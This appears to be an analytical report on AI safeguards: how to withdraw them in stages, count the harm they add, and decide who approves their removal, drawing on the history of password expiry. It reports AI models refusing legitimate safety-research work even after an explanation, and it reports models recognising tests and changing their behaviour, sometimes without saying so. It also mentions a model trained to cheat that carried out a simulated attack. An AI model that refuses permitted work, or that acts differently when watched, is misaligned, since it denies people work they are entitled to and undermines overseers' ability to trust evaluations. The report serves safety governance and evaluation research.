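A test that finds no misbehavior is more convincing if it can also catch a model known to misbehave. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the attack was possible in the simulation.

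### Withdrawing a safeguard in stages

When a lab suspects that a safeguard does more harm than good, it can remove the safeguard gradually while something else limits the damage. One example is the hypothetical cut-off that interrupted an agent's overnight jobs and left databases half converted. The company could first run each job on a copy of the data and have the cut-off flag the commands it would normally stop, but let them run. Staff could then check whether the flagged commands did any damage.

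Next, the company could disable the cut-off for a random 5% of live jobs, with a recent backup ready to restore. If those went well, it could extend this to 25% of jobs and eventually to all of them. It should decide beforehand how many jobs each stage needs and what result would make it turn the cut-off back on. If it can tolerate serious damage in at most one job in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 jobs in a row without serious damage before it moves to the next stage.

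Staged withdrawal shows what happens in real use without the safeguard, which the company mostly has to infer when it uses the other methods. But the fallback hides some of the harm, since a job on a copy can't disrupt customers. A new model may also arrive halfway through and change the results, so the company should keep the cut-off on for a random group of jobs throughout. The method suits safeguards against accidents better than those against attackers, who may notice that a filter has gone and send more requests.

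In aviation, EASA let each airline decide whether to keep its two-person cockpit rule between 2016 and 2026, which gave the agency an unplanned ten-year comparison between airlines that kept the rule and those that didn't. But because the airlines chose for themselves, the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

### Counting the harm a safeguard adds

Blocked work is the easiest kind of added harm to count. A lab can take a random sample of blocks, judge how many were wrong and estimate how much harm each wrong one did, which depends on the setting. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action in an ordinary session, the agent usually finds another way, so the user loses little. But when nobody is there to ask, repeated blocks end the whole job.

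Logs of blocks leave out tasks that people have stopped attempting, so a lab also has to ask its staff about those tasks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* how models' caution got in the way of the team's own safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text that described test scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. In another project, which aimed to make models mistake a test for real use, it refused until a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered. An early version of Opus 4.5 refused even when given the explanation.

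A lab can measure lost visibility by staging a harmless event behind the barrier, timing how long the security team takes to notice it, and then repeating the test without the barrier. For example, a company that uses Claude Cowork could upload a dummy file from inside the virtual machine and see whether its own security software raises an alert.

Relaxed caution is harder to measure because it often shows up in somebody else's decisions. A lab could tell a random half of its reviewers that an automatic checker has already screened the agent's actions, then compare how many planted threats each half catches. It could also compare how much access teams give their agents with and without human review. That would help estimate how many more dangerous actions agents attempt when people rely on a reviewer, a figure missing from the case against approval prompts.

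A lab can then put these costs into the same units as the harm prevented. Suppose agents would take 50 dangerous actions a year, each costing $20,000, and a checker misses between 9% and 30% of them. It prevents between $700,000 and $910,000 of damage. It also wrongly blocks 2,000 harmless actions:

| Cost of each wrongful block | Harm added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| $100, when an agent simply tries again | $200,000 | +$500,000 to +$710,000 |
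| $400, when blocks often end overnight jobs | $800,000 | −$100,000 to +$110,000 |

In the first case, 52 test actions are enough to justify keeping the checker, because it does more good than harm throughout the range. In the second, the lab can't tell whether the checker does net harm. The lab needs either a larger test or a way to stop blocks from ending jobs, which would probably take fewer resources.

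### Models that recognise a test

Some of these measurements depend on what a model chooses to do, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. An outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

A model's ability to recognise a test affects some methods more than others. If a lab runs a monitor on recorded actions, the agent that took them can no longer react, although the monitor might recognise planted material. New runs are more vulnerable because the agent can still change its behaviour. The customer setup in OpenAI's evaluation may have changed both the model's instructions and whether it thought it was being tested, and the hundredfold figure doesn't separate the two effects.

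Models recognise some tests much more easily than others. Souly and colleagues built simulated coding sessions from tasks their staff had given Claude. When asked to tell these from the real sessions, the best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the models recognised as tests most of the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, largely because such sensitive tasks are unusual. With its reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

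The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises three studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models take fewer covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made the model misbehave more.

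Studies that suppress a model's awareness of being tested may overstate how much that awareness affects its behavior, though. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most when a model wrote that it was in a test. Such statements appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of answers, and holding those neurons at their usual level cut this to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, the model studied most closely, refusals of harmful requests also fell, but the missing statements explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. About half of it occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal, so the intervention weakened refusal as well as awareness.

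However, a model can act on its awareness of being tested without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used two models trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the difference in style between tests and normal use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in the other. Because both models were deliberately trained to do this, the experiment shows that a model can recognise a test without saying so, but not how often this happens.

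A lab can't use one number to correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this awareness and found that they barely agreed. The direction of the error also varies. Models tend to refuse more when they think they are in a safety test, which makes them look safer than they are, but Anthropic's models acted more harmfully in hacking exercises when they thought the targets were fake.

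Tests are harder for models to recognise when they use real tasks, as Souly and colleagues did. A lab can also reduce the effect of recognition by comparing two versions of a safeguard under the same conditions. If recognising the test lowers the rate of bad behaviour by ten percentage points with both versions, the difference between them stays the same. The comparison fails if one version makes the situation look more like a test, so a lab should check whether models mention testing more often with one version than the other. This check can miss models that recognise the test but don't mention it.

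## Who should decide to remove or replace a safeguard, and how?

A lab that finds a safeguard harmful can repair it, restrict it to settings where its assumption still holds, add a second safeguard, replace it or remove it. Computer security has already faced this choice with mandatory password expiry, the rule that users must choose a new password every few months. Security agencies recommended it for decades and now advise against it, and its history offers an example of each option:

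| Option | Example from password expiry | Evidence needed | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the assumption | A computer generates each new password, so the old one gives no clue to it | A test showing that the assumption now holds | Repair and test before relying on the safeguard again |
| Restrict the safeguard | Companies keep expiry only where they can't detect stolen passwords | A reliable way to tell the two settings apart | Protect the other settings first, then end the rule there |
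| Add a second safeguard | Users also need a code from a phone | Evidence that it stops what the first one misses | Add it, then check whether the first is still worth having |
| Replace the safeguard | Users change a password only when there is evidence of theft | A comparison of old and new on the same cases | Run both, then stop the old one |
| Remove the safeguard | Companies drop the rule and put nothing in its place | Evidence that it is worse than nothing, not just worse than an alternative | Withdraw it in stages, with a way to restore it |

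A replacement should usually be running before the old safeguard stops, because the lab may be wrong about the harm. Suppose a lab is 80% sure that a safeguard does more harm than good, and needs a month to build a replacement. Keeping the safeguard for that month costs $20,000 if the lab is right, and removing it costs $200,000 if the lab is wrong. The expected cost is $16,000 for keeping it and $40,000 for removing it. The lab should remove the safeguard before the replacement is ready only if the lab is more than about 91% sure.

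The exception is a safeguard that attackers or agents are actively exploiting, like OpenAI's package mirror. The lab should shut it off and pause the work that depended on it.

Tightening a safeguard carries less security risk than loosening it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that if enforcement stays the same, narrowing the list of permitted actions can't allow anything that was forbidden before. Widening the list can, so the paper recommends that a policy authorise every relaxation and that software keep enforcing the remaining limits. But a tighter rule can still do harm by interrupting legitimate work, so it should be checked too.

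### Why passwords had to expire

The US Defense Department published the classic argument for expiry in 1985. A user may never learn that somebody has stolen a password, so Brand and Makey (1985), in *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, recommended changing it at least once a year to cut off the thief. A time limit also leaves less time for guessing. They calculated the chance *P* that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime as:

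*P* = *L* × *R* / *S*

Here *L* is the password's lifetime, *R* is the number of guesses an attacker can make per unit of time, and *S* is the number of possible passwords. In Brand and Makey's example, a network allowed 8.5 guesses a minute, so an attacker who guessed continuously for a year would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding a password of nine random letters. Halving the lifetime halves that chance, but adding one letter divides it by 26. They noted that lifetime wasn't the critical factor here, as long as users changed the password at least once a year.

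They also wanted computers to generate all passwords, because people choose ones that are easy to guess. This mattered for expiry too, because a new password locks out a thief only if the thief can't work it out from the old one.

Many organisations kept the time limit on passwords but let users choose their own, and some shortened the limit to a month. As far as the computer scientist Eugene Spafford could find, the monthly rule came from defence contractors who had estimated that their mainframe would need several months to try every possible password (*Security Myths and Passwords*, CERIAS, 2006). Auditors later began to expect the rule as "best practice". An early article for auditors, Branstad and Gallegos' *Auditing Password Usage*, encouraged them to check companies against a federal standard that covered password lifetime. By 2006, attackers could use networks of hijacked computers,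 so the mainframe estimate was largely out of date.

### What users did

The first large study of password expiration came 25 years after the Defense Department's guideline. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied password histories from more than 7,700 old university accounts. They wrote a program that tried small changes to a user's old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". An attacker who had a stolen password file and could test guesses freely could use the program to find the next password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker who had to guess through the login page could find it for 17%, in fewer than five guesses on average.

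Password expiry was therefore much weaker than its supporters believed, but it still stopped this attack on most accounts. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether expiry also led people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no comparable accounts without it.

*User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) surveyed American workers about password expiry. Those who had to change their passwords didn't report choosing simpler ones or reusing passwords from other accounts more often. Their new passwords also seemed no stronger than the old ones. These are self-reports, and people may not admit to bad habits, but they are evidence against the common claim that expiry makes passwords worse.

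The time lost to password changes is clearer. Habib and colleagues cite a survey of 4,573 US Department of Commerce employees, which estimated that each spent 12.4 hours a year changing passwords under a 90-day limit, or about 57,000 hours in total. The evidence against expiry therefore mainly shows that it wasted a lot of time for little protection, not that accounts would have been safer if the rule had been removed without a replacement.

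### From advice to prohibition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets password rules for federal agencies, and many companies follow them. Its older guidelines called for regular password changes, according to ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book*. By April 2009, NIST staff had doubts about this advice. In a draft *Guide to Enterprise Password Management*, Scarfone and Souppaya (2009) wrote that password expiry helps in some cases but is useless if, for instance, a keystroke-recording program also captures the new password. They also warned that frequent changes lead users to choose weak passwords and reuse them. NIST never finalised the draft and retired it in 2016.

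In June 2017, NIST reversed its position and wrote that services "should not" require periodic password changes. *Digital Identity Guidelines Frequently Asked Questions* explains that people who expect to change a password soon tend to choose a weaker one, then make a predictable change to it, which gives a false sense of security. Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that people make predictable changes, but Habib and colleagues' surveys don't support the claim that they choose weaker passwords.

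In NIST's terminology, "should not" discourages a practice without forbidding it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed the wording to "shall not", so a service that requires periodic password changes no longer conforms. Services must still force a change when there is evidence of compromise. They must also reject common or leaked passwords and limit failed login attempts. A password that is a user's only protection must have at least 15 characters. NIST has replaced expiry with measures that deal more directly with guessing and theft.

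### Why the reversal took so long

Companies were slow to follow the new advice. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) stopped recommending regular password changes in 2020. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, surveyed German companies in 2019 and 2023. When asked to describe their password rules, 39 of 52 companies reported expiry in 2019 and 28 of 72 did in 2023. When asked more directly in 2023, 45% did. The researchers recruited through the BSI's newsletter, so other companies may have been slower still.

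Some companies kept expiry because they thought it made them safer. Others said that a chief executive, a customer or an official rule required it. One company was dropping expiry but wrote that "the auditor still has to be convinced."

Audits discourage companies from changing safeguards because they usually check whether a company follows a rule, not whether the rule works. In April 2019, Microsoft's *Security baseline draft for Windows 10 v1903 and Windows Server v1903* removed a 60-day limit on password age from the company's recommended settings. Microsoft explained that auditors could mark down an organisation for choosing a longer limit or none, even if it had much better protections.

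Many companies also had no replacement for password expiry. The BSI wants companies to detect compromised passwords, and to consider regular password changes only if they can't. In 2023, 25 of the 66 companies that answered Gerlitz and colleagues' question about detection had no technical checks for compromised passwords. They often lacked money, time or staff, and one cited a conflict with its works council.

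No accident forced a decision either. Angela Sasse, a security researcher at Ruhr University Bochum (2025), says early results from her department suggest that most companies follow the motto "If it ain't broke, don't fix it" and invest in something better only after a security incident or when customers start to leave. A few wasted minutes per employee don't look like an incident. Managers also have a reason to keep the rule, because nobody takes the blame for lost time, but a manager who dropped the rule just before a break-in would probably be blamed.

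Habit and confusion added to the delay. In Habib and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents agreed that password expiry made an intruder less likely to log in to their account. In September 2024, Hickford told NIST in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* that many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended password expiry.

### Who should approve the change?

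Companies kept password expiry partly because the burden was spread thinly across their employees. Safeguards burden an AI lab more directly, by delaying research and reducing sales, so the lab has a stronger motive to drop them. A lab that may remove any safeguard it calls counterproductive can also remove effective ones that slow its research or reduce its sales, but a ban on removing safeguards would let harmful ones accumulate, as happened with passwords.

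Suppose a misuse filter prevents $500,000 of harm to outsiders each year, does $200,000 of harm to honest users, and costs the developer $1 million in lost sales. It prevents $300,000 more harm than it causes. A developer that counts lost sales as harm would instead calculate a net loss of $700,000 and could call the filter counterproductive. A proposal to remove a safeguard should therefore list the developer's financial gain separately and justify the removal without counting it.

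A lab's own staff can decide fastest and know its systems best, but the people who approve removing or replacing a safeguard may be the ones it slows down. Anthropic, for example, left the exercises on impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training because employees preferred the model without them, and later called the omission a mistake.

Outside reviewers have less to gain from removing a safeguard, but they can be slow. NIST says its 2025 revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. A lab would train several new models in that time. A small team can work much faster, as the three researchers did in their six days at OpenAI, but it depends on the lab for access and information.

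Publishing the reasons lets people with no stake in the decision find mistakes. Within days of Microsoft's announcement, one reader argued that companies should adopt a second login check everywhere before anyone dropped password expiry. Microsoft's Aaron Margosis replied that companies could keep the setting if they wanted it. When another reader called the change a mistake, Margosis answered that expiry gives little protection when it is still weeks away. A security tester then objected that attackers also use old lists of stolen passwords, and that a password stolen a year earlier makes an attack trivial if the user has never had to change it.

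The tester had found a real benefit of password expiry that Microsoft's argument left out, although companies can get it more directly by checking new passwords against leaked lists and forcing a change after a leak. Microsoft recommended such alternatives but couldn't enforce them through the same settings, so a company that only copied the new settings could have lost expiry without gaining a replacement.

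Publishing decisions about safeguards doesn't by itself prevent bad ones, and it can show attackers which safeguards are gone. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This puts some pressure on a developer that weakens its general commitments, but a developer can remove an individual filter or monitor without changing its framework.

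A sensible arrangement would let a security lead suspend a safeguard immediately for a fixed period, provided something else limits the damage. Permanent removal would need approval from someone who doesn't benefit from it, and also from an outside reviewer if the safeguard protects people outside the lab. The lab would then publish its reasons, leaving out details that help attackers. It would also set a date by which each safeguard's owner must justify keeping it, so that harmful safeguards don't accumulate. No lab has tested this exact arrangement. Because it would take staff time, small changes with little effect on outsiders should need only internal approval.

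### Which rules require a new review?

Some laws and company policies already require a new assessment when an AI system changes, but many of them mainly cover changes to the model. The dangerous change may instead be in how the model is deployed, such as when thousands of agents start sharing a server.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Moving an unchanged model into a riskier job can count as a substantial modification, and a company that turns a general system into a high-risk one can take on the provider's duties. But the requirement doesn't cover most coding agents, which aren't high-risk systems, or a lab's private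 test environment, which isn't on the market.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with a safety chapter for the most capable ones. Developers that sign it agree to update their report on a model when something materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. The code's examples of this include new tools and new ways of using the model or building it into other systems.

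NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI through *overlays*, each of which selects and adjusts controls for one kind of system. In August 2025, it proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, which can share ways out of a sandbox with each other. The existing catalogue already calls for organisations to reassess risk after significant changes to a system's surroundings, and to analyse the security effects of a change before making it.

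| Rule | What triggers a new review | Does it cover a new context with the same model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification to a high-risk system | Sometimes, mainly if the intended purpose changes |
| EU code of practice (2025) | A material change that undermines the developer's case for safety | Yes, for developers that sign it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | New frontier models, major new agents, or changes in deployment that make earlier reports inapplicable | Yes, but only for the severe risks it tracks |
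| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version) | A large increase in effective training compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in getting more out of a model | Mostly no |
| NIST's control catalogue | Significant changes to a system, its environment or other conditions that affect security | Yes, for organisations that apply it |

NIST's trigger best fits OpenAI's package mirror, which became more dangerous in June 2026, when OpenAI began training a more persistent model. Anthropic's 2025 trigger might have led to new tests of such a model, but not necessarily to a review of the server its agents shared. Even NIST's broad wording works only if someone recognises that a change is significant, and OpenAI's staff failed to do so with the message board.

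### Events that should prompt a review

A lab can rely less on that judgement by naming specific events in advance. The owner of each affected safeguard would then have to check its assumptions after any of these:

- An agent gets a new tool, permission or network destination. Sandboxes and allowlists may assume that it has no such access.
- Several agents gain a place where they can all write, such as a package server or a stored memory. Tests of one agent at a time no longer show what the group can do.
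- The model moves to a new host, such as a customer's offline network. The developer may lose the ability to see its use, fix it or stop it.
- A new class of user arrives, such as automated programs instead of people, or beginners instead of programmers. Rate limits, filters and approval prompts may no longer suit them.
- The lab starts training or testing a more capable model. The review can't wait for public release.
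- Someone switches off another safeguard, even for a single test. The remaining ones may have depended on it.
- A freely available model catches up with one that has a misuse filter. The filter may then block defenders more than attackers.
- Staff start working around a safeguard, or the same assumption fails at another company.
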